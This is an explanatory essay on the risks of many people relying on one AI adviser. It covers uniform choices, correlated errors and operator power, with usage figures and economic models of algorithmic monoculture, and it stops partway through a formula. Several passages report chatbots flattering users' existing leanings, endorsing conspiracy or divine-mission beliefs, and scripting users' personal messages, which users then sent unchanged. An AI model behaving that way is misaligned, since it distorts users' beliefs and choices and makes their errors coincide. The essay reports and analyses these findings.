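# Reliance on a single AI adviser: uniform choices, concentrated power and common failure

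## What it means for many people to share one adviser

A monoculture of advice exists when many people rely on one advisory system, or on several that give similar answers. These systems are mostly AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. They run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce a plausible reply. People now ask chatbots questions they used to take to a doctor, a lawyer or a friend.

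Suppose a million people are unsure whether to change jobs, and half of them would leave if they got no advice. They all consult the same AI system, and its replies all lean towards leaving. If 300,000 follow the advice and the other 700,000 do what they would have done anyway, 650,000 people leave instead of 500,000. The advice may have been sensible in most cases, but one system's lean has changed what 150,000 people did. None of them can see the pattern, because each saw only their own conversation.

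If the people in the example above had each tossed a coin instead, half would have gone each way and the total would have stayed at 500,000, even though a coin can sway large decisions. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2021) let undecided people settle hard choices with a coin toss, and about 22,500 did so, according to *Randomised experiment*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. On important questions such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people were more likely to make a change if the coin came up for it.

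Uptake is the share of advice that people act on, which is three in ten in the example. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of choices or opinions across people, whether or not each person's own choices improve. In the example, an even split became 65 to 35. The operator is the company or other body that trains, configures and runs the system. The system is a single point of failure if a fault in it alone can stop or corrupt everything that depends on it.

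Correlated error is the tendency of different people or systems to be wrong on the same questions at the same time. Suppose a million people each ask a different adviser, and each adviser is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. On any question, about 100,000 people get bad advice, give or take a few hundred. If they all ask one adviser with the same error rate, and it gives everyone the same reply, the average over many questions is still 100,000, but on any single question either nobody gets bad advice or all million people do. A labour market or health service that can absorb 100,000 mistakes may not be able to absorb a million at once.

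### Three harms that can occur separately

Critics of shared advice object that it makes people's choices alike, makes their mistakes coincide, and gives one party influence over everybody. They tend to treat these as a single complaint, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Choices can become alike without anyone making a mistake. If every chatbot recommends fitting a smoke alarm, homes become more similar and safer. A chatbot's operator gains little power by giving this advice, because any fire brigade would contradict the chatbot if it changed its answer.

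People who share an adviser can make the same mistake even when their choices differ. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending patterns recommended in standard economic models. He also found recurring flaws in the advice, including a failure to adjust spending properly when income changes suddenly. A young renter and a homeowner near retirement would get quite different plans with this same flaw, and a recession would reveal it in both plans at once.

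A shared slant can even push people in opposite directions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, tested whether a chatbot sides with the user. Its advice was disproportionately sympathetic to participants' initial leanings, so a worker who wants to quit and a colleague who wants to stay would each hear a friendly case for their own plan. Yet on average the conversations moved participants away from their initial leanings, so the slant of a text is a poor guide to what its readers then do.

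An adviser's operator can gain influence even when people's choices stay diverse and the advice is sound. For example, it could steer job-seekers to many different employers, all of them reasonable matches and all of them its paying clients. Hardly anyone would be worse off, but the operator would have a say in who works where. Conversely, if rival companies train their systems on much the same text and the systems answer alike, choices converge and the systems make the same errors, even though no single company can steer the result. Breaking up a dominant provider would therefore reduce its influence but might not reduce uniformity or shared errors.

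Outsiders can also gain some influence when many people share one adviser. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a human adviser whose client may also consult a widely available AI system. The adviser can put the same question to the system, anticipate the answer the client would get and slant their own recommendation to offset it. The more likely the client is to consult the system, the stronger the adviser's incentive to do this. Nobody could do this as easily if every client had a different private confidant.

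### How authority passes to an adviser nobody appointed

People can hand decisions to a chatbot without any vote or formal agreement. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) distinguishes delegation from seeking information, though the two look the same from outside. In delegation, an AI-generated recommendation, interpretation or framing enters a consequential decision with little independent verification, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation by the user. Someone who asks what notice period a contract requires is seeking information, but someone who resigns because the reply recommended it, without checking further, is delegating. Framing matters because a person can reject the recommendation and still choose only among the options the reply listed.

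People probably move gradually from checking an adviser's answers to accepting them unchecked. After someone has checked twenty answers and found them all correct, checking seems like wasted effort, and they stop. They can still overrule the adviser but see no reason to. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno make the same point about organisations that keep a human "in the loop". They argue that when time is short or volume is high, the human comes to approve decisions without scrutiny, while the machine supplies the options and the default. They add that doctors and lawyers work within systems of accountability, whereas a chatbot's user may have no recourse if the advice is bad.

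A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, suggests a further mechanism. Two people who disagree can each move towards the other, but a user can do little to shift a model, so most of the change is in the user's views. This is overstated, given the evidence above that chatbots shift towards the views of whoever is talking to them. However, a user cannot change the model that other people will use. The post also raises a concern that this evidence does not weaken, which is that training commits a model to some view of what a good outcome is, and users can take on that view without having chosen it.

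*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 people, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Of the participants who discussed their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The figure was 60% for severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. This uptake is high, but it isn't yet delegation in the strict sense. The figures are self-reported, and someone who followed the advice may have asked a doctor first, or may have already planned to do the same thing.

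There is also evidence that people weigh the reasons they get. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that existing studies do not establish widespread delegation, since most measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use. They propose testing instead whether people adopt a recommendation that conflicts with their prior view or an expert's, and whether, over time, they search less, ask for fewer second opinions and become less willing to justify the decision in their own words.

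### Six conditions for a monoculture of advice

A monoculture of advice requires more than many people using AI. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, it depends on six measurable conditions. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each condition.

| Condition | What it changes | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of providers | How many people put their questions to the same few operators | Usage records and market shares |
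| Similarity across models | Whether switching to a rival system brings a different answer | Audits that put the same questions to many systems |
| Personalisation | Whether two users of one system get different advice | Audits with varied user profiles; long-running experiments with people |
| Variety of prompts | Whether differences in wording and context draw out different advice | Usage records; audits that vary the wording |
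| Uptake | How much of the advice people act on | Trials that follow people up after the conversation |
| Link from advice to action | How far the advice changes what people do | Randomised experiments; recorded failures |

The first two conditions can substitute for each other. Ten providers still create a monoculture if they all give the same answer, and a single provider doesn't necessarily create one if its answers vary enough from user to user.

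Uptake and the link overlap, but one way to separate them is to ask what would have happened without the advice. Uptake includes everyone who did what the reply recommended, even people who would have done it anyway, while the link is only the difference the advice made. Levitt's coin measured the link cleanly because chance alone decided how each person's coin landed. Asking people in a survey whether they followed a chatbot's advice measures uptake.

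This table leaves out mathematical models, which take conditions like these as inputs and derive what follows. They can show that a monoculture would do harm under certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also make a prediction that goes beyond the six: homogenisation should be strongest where users have little access to other expertise. People who cannot afford a lawyer or a financial adviser would then be the most exposed, though they also gain the most from a competent chatbot.

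### From maize to operating systems to algorithms

The worry about common failure began in farming. During the 1960s American seed companies adopted Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that spared them from removing corn tassels by hand, and by 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the country's corn carried it. A new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was exceptionally virulent on those plants. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts the loss at about 16 percent of the US crop.

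The crop was less uniform than this suggests. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the University of Illinois scientist Art Hooker noted that spring that the hybrids came from many inbred lines. This variety didn't protect the crop, because the lines shared a weakness. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail for the same reason. Chatbots with different brand names could fail in this way if they all run on the same underlying model.

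*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* calls the blight an unlucky consequence of an advance in seed production, whereas textbooks often present it as a blunder by breeders who ignored the dangers of uniformity. The paper also points out that the epidemic lasted a single year. The plant pathologist Jerald Pataky likewise describes a series of changes that each solved a specific production problem but together left the crop nearly uniformly susceptible. So a monoculture can arise from several sensible decisions, and the harm it does depends a good deal on how fast people can replace what they share.

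*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known statement of the argument in computer security. Geer later gave Stephanie Forrest probable credit, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, for first using the word "monoculture" in computing, in 1997. When *CyberInsecurity* was published, Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread fast because the next machine was very likely to run the same software. Geer and colleagues pointed out that spare copies protect a system against random faults, but that only a different kind of machine helps against an attack that every copy is open to. This distinction applies well to advice, because asking the same chatbot a second time gives you a spare copy. Although the worms were a real problem, the report's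 remedies call for some caution because the trade association that published it had already warned against Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case.

The comparison has limits. Office workers had to use Microsoft's programs because everyone they exchanged documents with did, but an AI adviser works just as well for someone whose neighbour uses a different one.

The idea then passed from security to algorithms. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same algorithm for the same kind of decision, whereas in a polyculture they use different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed in a model that firms sharing a more accurate algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even without a shock comparable to a crop blight or computer worm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*,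 warn against settling the question with "a quick analogy with agriculture" and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed.

### Deciding about people and advising them

Nearly all of this literature concerns decisions about people, especially hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) defines its subject as collective reliance on algorithmically curated advice, but in its model the advice goes to firms choosing candidates. The most prominent objection in the field is that an applicant rejected by one algorithm will be rejected everywhere. That objection barely applies to a person who asks a chatbot what to do.

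A rejected job applicant cannot decline a hiring algorithm's decision, but people can ignore advice, so how often they follow it matters much more with an AI adviser. People also write their own questions, so the same adviser may give two people different answers. A general adviser may influence someone's diet, marriage and vote, whereas a hiring algorithm decides only one matter.

The largest difference between sharing a hiring ranking and sharing personal advice is scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate can take only one job. Firms that share a ranking cannot all hire the top person, so most have to go further down the list, which forces some variety. They contrast this with film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, although juries that want an audience have a reason to differ. Most personal advice has no such limit, and a million people can adopt the same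 diet. Career advice falls in between, because any number of people can be advised to retrain as electricians, but they will later have to compete for a limited number of vacancies.

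## How many people ask the same AI systems for advice

OpenAI said in late September 2026 that its chatbot ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The count had passed one billion in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people were paying for the service by December.

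Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, put the 700 million weekly users in July 2025 at around 10% of the world's adults. By the same calculation, 1.2 billion is about 17%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI counts accounts rather than people, and counts someone twice if they use ChatGPT on two devices without logging in. Use also varies widely between countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A flaw in ChatGPT's advice would therefore affect a much larger share of people in some countries than in others.

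Google's chatbot Gemini may not be far behind. In October Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had reached one billion users (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). This is a monthly count, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). It includes people who open the app once and don't return for weeks, so the weekly figure is probably a good deal lower. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, but that figure isn't comparable with either count.

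### ChatGPT's share of the market

ChatGPT's share is falling, but estimates of it differ widely depending on whether they include mobile apps. Both estimates below use data from the analytics firm Similarweb. The browser figures come from Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). The figures that include apps come from the Russian-language article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), which summarises a report by the marketing agency Graphite.

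| Assistant | Browser visits, October 2025 | Browser visits, September 2026 | Web visits and mobile app sessions, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.8% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 13.6% | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude | 2.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Smaller rivals | 11.4% | 8.1% | 6.8% |

The estimates differ so much because most people use ChatGPT on a phone. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had about 61 billion sessions in September, while the browser data include only 5.9 billion visits. If the two counts are comparable, the browser data miss about nine-tenths of ChatGPT use, and the figure that includes phone apps is the better guide. That figure still leaves out desktop apps. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* notes that Graphite sells online marketing services and Similarweb sells the data.

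Neither estimate covers AI advice that people get without opening a chatbot. Google now shows AI-written answers on 62% of US searches, according to Graphite's report. Someone who types a question about chest pain into Google may read its AI's advice without ever visiting Gemini, so the table probably understates Google's influence.

ChatGPT is losing share even when the count includes apps. Search Engine Journal reports that sessions with six leading assistants grew 37% in the year to September, while ChatGPT's grew 24%. These figures imply that its share was roughly 90% a year earlier.

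Another measure of concentration is the chance that two visits picked at random went to the same chatbot. For browser visits, this chance fell from about 54% in October 2025 to 39% in September 2026. On Graphite's figures, which include apps, it is still about 67%. As this chance falls, advice becomes more varied only if the rival chatbots give different answers.

### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard estimated how much of ChatGPT's use is requests for guidance. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and then a language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" is meaningless without context.

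The study's sample excluded business accounts, under-18s, people who weren't logged in and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. No researcher read the messages, so the team checked the model's labels against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

The largest group, at about 29% of messages, was "practical guidance", which is help that depends on the user's situation, such as a training plan for a particular runner. "Seeking information", at 24%, covers questions that should have the same answer for everybody, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Uniform answers are therefore a worry mainly for practical guidance.

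But 29% overstates how many messages ask for advice in the everyday sense, because more than a third of practical guidance is tutoring or teaching. The rest makes up about 19% of all messages, and some of those are requests for creative ideas. General how-to advice makes up 8.5% of all messages, and questions about health, fitness and beauty add to that. In a second classification, 49% of messages counted as "asking", but this includes factual questions, such as who was president after Lincoln.

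People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a fifth of them asked for advice, which would be about 260 million to 520 million requests a day.

Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. This conflicts with a 2025 analysis by Zao-Sanders, which ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues point out that Zao-Sanders collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people are probably more likely to post about an AI therapist than about a recipe. But the 1.9% figure may be too low, because the classifier gives each message a single category, and one of the writing categories is personal communication. A request for a breakup message could therefore count as writing, even if the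 reply shapes how the relationship ends.

The mix of topics has probably changed since mid-2025. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said in autumn 2026 that users had moved into finance and health questions over the past year. This is a company executive's account, and the Free Press Journal's report of it gives no share for either topic.

### Asking for advice and acting on it

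Surveys are the other main source of evidence on who asks AI for advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies of people consulting AI about health, law, money and emotional support, and add that younger people appear more willing to turn to it for guidance on important matters. Their list omits voting, where one adviser's slant could matter a great deal.

It is easy to read too much into survey figures. MIT Sloan's headline that half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice doesn't show how often they ask, or whether they wanted a definition of compound interest or a decision about their pension. Chatterji and colleagues also see reasons to expect bias when people report their own AI use.

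Counts of users and messages also don't show whether people act on the advice, let alone whether they act on it without checking, which is what delegation means. Widespread delegation is still unproven. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that earlier research on automation gives no reason to assume it, since people sometimes rely too much on machines and sometimes stop using them after seeing a mistake.

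### Professionals and governments

At work, people use ChatGPT more to produce things than to get advice. Chatterji and colleagues classified 56% of work-related messages as "doing", such as drafting an email, and 35% as "asking". Still, making decisions and solving problems was among the five most common work uses in nearly all occupations, so a flaw in ChatGPT's advice could reach managers, engineers and sales staff at the same time.

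Governments use the same few systems. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, collects examples from Germany, Switzerland and the UK. In summer 2025 Redbox, a chatbot built by the British government, had over 6,000 users who sent it 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office is moving to Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has arranged access to ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants.

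Redbox's closure reduced variety less than it might seem, because Redbox ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on a model from Meta. A government that owns its chatbot can still share the underlying model, and its errors, with millions of other people.

Much less is known about what officials ask. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day structuring his thoughts with chatbots, especially Claude. He gives it rough ideas, asks it to structure them and make two or three additions, thinks about the reply, and repeats this four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

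New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The seven prompts were fairly simple and included a request for podcasts to appear on and a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". Neither Kyle's case nor Wildberger's shows a chatbot deciding policy. Wildberger describes something closer to reliance than Kyle's prompts show, though he also describes thinking between rounds.

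AlgorithmWatch's most dramatic example is the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots suggested the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that the link between the chatbots and the tariffs is unprovable. The formula is also very simple, so officials could have come up with it without a chatbot.

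Official guidance may make governments' use of AI more uniform. Some of the guides that AlgorithmWatch reviewed offer officials sample prompts, and officials who phrase their questions alike are more likely to get similar answers. Their agreement could then look like independent judgement when much of it came from one system. AlgorithmWatch doesn't know how often officials follow this guidance.

### Signs of deference in real conversations

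In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that users were handing over their judgement. The team, which included Anthropic staff, calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

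They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts their picture of reality. It might press them into ranking economic needs above the environment, which distorts their value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express their real position, which distorts their action.

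A transcript rarely shows someone's true values, so the team mostly measured the potential for each distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, the potential is moderate if a user regularly delegates significant individual decisions, and severe if they outsource many decisions across different parts of life.

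Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though above one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those about health and wellness, but less than 1% of those about software development.

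The team also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these figures as lower bounds because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

The classifier's accuracy matters a lot at such low rates. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated severe still counts as within one level. If the classifier wrongly rated even one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up most of the 0.076%. The classifier could equally have missed severe cases, and the first screening step missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe ones.

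These rates are also only an indirect guide to how many users get the same advice, because conversations in which users all follow the same sound suggestion can be rated "none". Many of the severe cases involved Claude endorsing a user's own belief in a conspiracy or a divine mission. Those beliefs can differ between users, so endorsing them does harm without making users think alike.

Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted action, the most common pattern was "complete scripting", in which Claude wrote ready-to-use messages or plans and users appeared to adopt them unchanged. Personal relationships were the most frequent subject. If many people send messages written by one system, the same phrasing and the same assumptions about what makes a good relationship can spread among people who never discuss them with each other.

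Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and a change in who submits ratings could explain it. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its chatbot to please users in the short term could unintentionally encourage deference.

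It is unclear how far the findings apply to ChatGPT. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where the risk was lowest, but computer programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues. If the rate for each topic were the same on ChatGPT as on Claude, ChatGPT's overall rate would probably be higher, because its users ask about code less often.

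## Models of shared error

Usage records count the people who consult one system, but they can't show what happens when that system is wrong. We can work out part of the answer from probability alone, as in the following example with invented numbers. Everyone in a large town must vote on the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a new bypass would reduce traffic. People who judge alone are right 70% of the time, independently of each other, and an AI adviser is right 90% of the time. A share f of the town adopts the adviser's answer, and the rest judge alone.

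If a fraction f of the town follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and everyone else decides independently and is right 70% of the time, average accuracy is 0.9f + 0.7(1 − f), or 0.7 + 0.2f, so every extra follower raises it. But when the adviser is wrong, so are all its followers, and only 0.7(1 − f) of the town is right. Once f exceeds two-sevenths, or about 29%, most of the town is wrong whenever the adviser is, which is one time in ten. Without the adviser, the majority would almost never be wrong, because independent mistakes largely cancel out in a big population.

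| Share who follow the adviser | Average accuracy | Share right when the adviser is right | Share right when the adviser is wrong | Chance that the majority errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% | Almost nil |
| 20% | 74% | 76% | 56% | Almost nil |
| 30% | 76% | 79% | 49% | 10% |
| 60% | 82% | 88% | 28% | 10% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The 29% threshold depends on how often people are right on their own. If they were right 60% of the time, 17% of the town following the adviser would be enough to make the majority wrong when the adviser is wrong. If they were right 90% of the time, it would take 44%. A better adviser makes the majority's failures rarer but doesn't change the threshold.

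The example also favors the unadvised town by assuming that people alone are usually right. A shared adviser is a risk on such questions, but it helps when the crowd would otherwise be wrong. Suppose a common misconception means that people alone are right only 40% of the time. Without the adviser, the majority is almost always wrong. Once more than a sixth of the town follows the adviser, the majority is wrong only one time in ten.

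On most questions the real share of followers is probably far below 29%, because few people ask a chatbot about any one matter. But if half the adults in a country asked chatbots how to vote in a referendum, the chatbots all gave the same advice, and 60% of those who asked took it, the share would be 30%.

### Why adding people stops helping

The unadvised town does so well because its mistakes are independent. A formula shows what happens when they aren't. Suppose n people each estimate the cost of a roof repair. Each person's error has variance s² (the average squared error, if the errors centre on zero), and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

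s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the variance can never fall below rs². Averaging reduces the part of each error that is peculiar to one person and leaves the part that everyone shares. If a typical error is £1,000 and r is zero, the average of 100 estimates has a typical error of £100. If r is 0.2, it is £456, and adding more people can never bring it below £447, the typical error for the average of five independent estimates.

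Even a small r can matter. In the town, when 30% of people follow the adviser, the correlation between two randomly chosen people's errors is only about 0.04, but that is enough to make the majority wrong one time in ten. The formula also leaves out any constant bias that everyone shares, because it adds nothing to the variance. Audits can measure how strongly real AI systems' errors are correlated.

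### When it matters that errors coincide

If harm adds up person by person, only average accuracy matters. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of people who are wrong at once, a shared adviser that is wrong one time in ten does ten times as much harm on average as separate advisers with the same error rate.

Votes are an extreme case, because mistakes don't change the result until the mistaken side reaches half, and then everyone gets the wrong result. In financial markets, a mistake that many people make together moves the price, and people who never asked for advice bear part of the loss. A navigation app can correctly tell one driver that a side street is quicker, but the street stops being quicker when a thousand drivers take it. The same can happen when one adviser recommends an asset or a line of work to everybody.

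Whether errors coincide matters much less when decisions are separate and reversible. If a chatbot recommends the wrong running shoes to a million people, each of them loses a little money and can buy another pair. Decisions to have an unnecessary operation are also separate, but the operation can't be reversed, so the harm is serious. Even then, the harm to each patient is no worse when others have the same operation, unless they all need the same hospital.

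Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find when outcomes depend on a single ranking than when they result from many interacting algorithms. A single correction can then reach everyone. This helps with harms that develop slowly, but the correction comes too late for a vote or a market crash.

### Two firms and one good algorithm

Each voter in the town has good reason to follow the adviser, but when they all do, the town is more likely to make the wrong decision. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a similar conflict in hiring, where firms' use of the same algorithm can lower the average quality of their hires.

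In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or an algorithm. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. One firm, chosen at random, hires the top candidate on its ranking, and the other then hires the highest remaining candidate on its own ranking.

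The firm that picks first wants only the most accurate ranking. If the second firm uses the same ranking, it gets the candidate in second place. If it uses an independent ranking, it gets its own top candidate whenever the two firms disagree about who is best. Kleinberg and Raghavan's first condition is that, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, either ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its second. Under this condition, the second firm prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one.

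As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the extra accuracy at some point exactly offsets what a firm loses by copying its rival. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiters. The second condition is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm chose badly, because good candidates are then more likely to be left. A firm that uses recruiters would therefore rather its rival used them too, so both firms would gain by dropping the algorithm together. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, both would still gain by dropping it together, but neither will drop it alone. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

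A small calculation with the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, gives a sense of the sizes involved. In this model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each firm's recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

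| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 6.19 instead of 6.21. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time rather than 11.6%, because anyone the algorithm ranks too low is ranked too low at both firms. When the firms judge separately, one can hire a candidate the other has underrated.

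The loss is tiny, and the paradox arises only within a narrow range of accuracy. In this example, the algorithm must put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. At least one firm would keep using its recruiters if the algorithm were less accurate, and both firms would gain from sharing a more accurate one.

The paradox can occur in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, but nothing in the model makes it the usual outcome. The losses in their own examples are small. In one the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct much worse cases if some workers cost more than they produce, including cases where the total value of the hires turns negative. The effect also depends on the kind of mistake. Under one standard ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm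 hiring second can even prefer its rival's ranking to an equally accurate one of its own.

### Many firms and the shape of the noise

Sharing a score can do much more harm when there are more firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with more applicants than jobs, in which all firms want the same people. Each firm sees a score for each applicant, which is the applicant's true value plus random noise. In a monoculture all firms use the same score, whereas in a polyculture each firm has its own. The resulting matching is stable, meaning that no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they got.

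In this model all firms end up with the same cutoff, and an applicant gets a job if at least one score is above it. The outcome depends on a single score under monoculture and on the highest of many scores under polyculture.

Peng and Garg compare hiring under polyculture to giving students a series of tests and judging each student on their best result. If extreme flukes are rare enough, everybody's best result contains about the same amount of luck, and the stronger students score higher. So as the number of firms grows, applicants above a certain true value almost always get jobs and those below it almost never do, even if each firm judges quite badly. Under monoculture the mistakes remain however many firms there are, so polyculture can select applicants better even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any single firm.

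This requires noise with a thinner tail than the exponential distribution, as the bell curve has. Peng and Garg (2024) later proved, in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, that long-tailed noise, in which wild misjudgements are fairly common, has the opposite effect. In their model of college admissions, nearly every applicant then gets a mistakenly high score from some college, and those scores decide who gets in. With enough colleges, the result is no better than a lottery, and one shared score would do better. In simulations with 2,000 students and 1,000 places, adding colleges improved selection when the noise was uniform, made it much worse when the noise was long-tailed, and made little difference when the noise was exponential, which lies in between.

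It isn't obvious which kind of noise AI advice has, but a chatbot that is usually close to the truth and occasionally invents something seems more like the long-tailed case. That would matter to someone who asks ten chatbots whether a business idea is good and acts on the most enthusiastic reply, which is the highest of ten scores. Taking the middle reply would be much safer, because the more chatbots they ask, the less the most enthusiastic reply depends on how good the idea is.

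Applicants may see monoculture differently from firms. In Peng and Garg's first model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets it at their favourite firm, since a score that is good enough for one firm is good enough for all. But some strong applicants who would almost certainly get a job under polyculture may get none under monoculture. Applying to more firms improves an applicant's chances only under polyculture, which therefore favours people who can afford more applications. In US college admissions, applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

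### When people overuse public information

Firms in the hiring models lose out when they want the same person as their rivals. Investors often have a motive to choose what others choose, because an asset is worth what other people will pay for it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied how this motive changes the effects of shared information.

In their model, each person wants to match the true state of the world and to stay close to what everyone else does. The weight on the second aim is c, a number between 0 and 1. Each person has a private signal about the truth. Everyone also sees the same public signal and knows that the others see it. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error.

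Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium people give it more:

α/[α + (1 − c)β]

If the signals are equally precise and c is a half, the public signal gets a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half. This is rational because the public signal is also the best guide to what other people will do. But the contest to guess what others will do is zero-sum, so society gains nothing from it, and any error in the public signal affects everyone's actions. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures was making markets too volatile. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found in a broader class of models that a motive to act alike makes people respond more to public information and makes their total action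 more volatile.

Morris and Shin concluded that a more precise public signal can leave people worse off. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that this happens only in very special circumstances. The algebra supports him. In the model, people's average squared distance from the truth is

[α + (1 − c)²β]/[α + (1 − c)β]²

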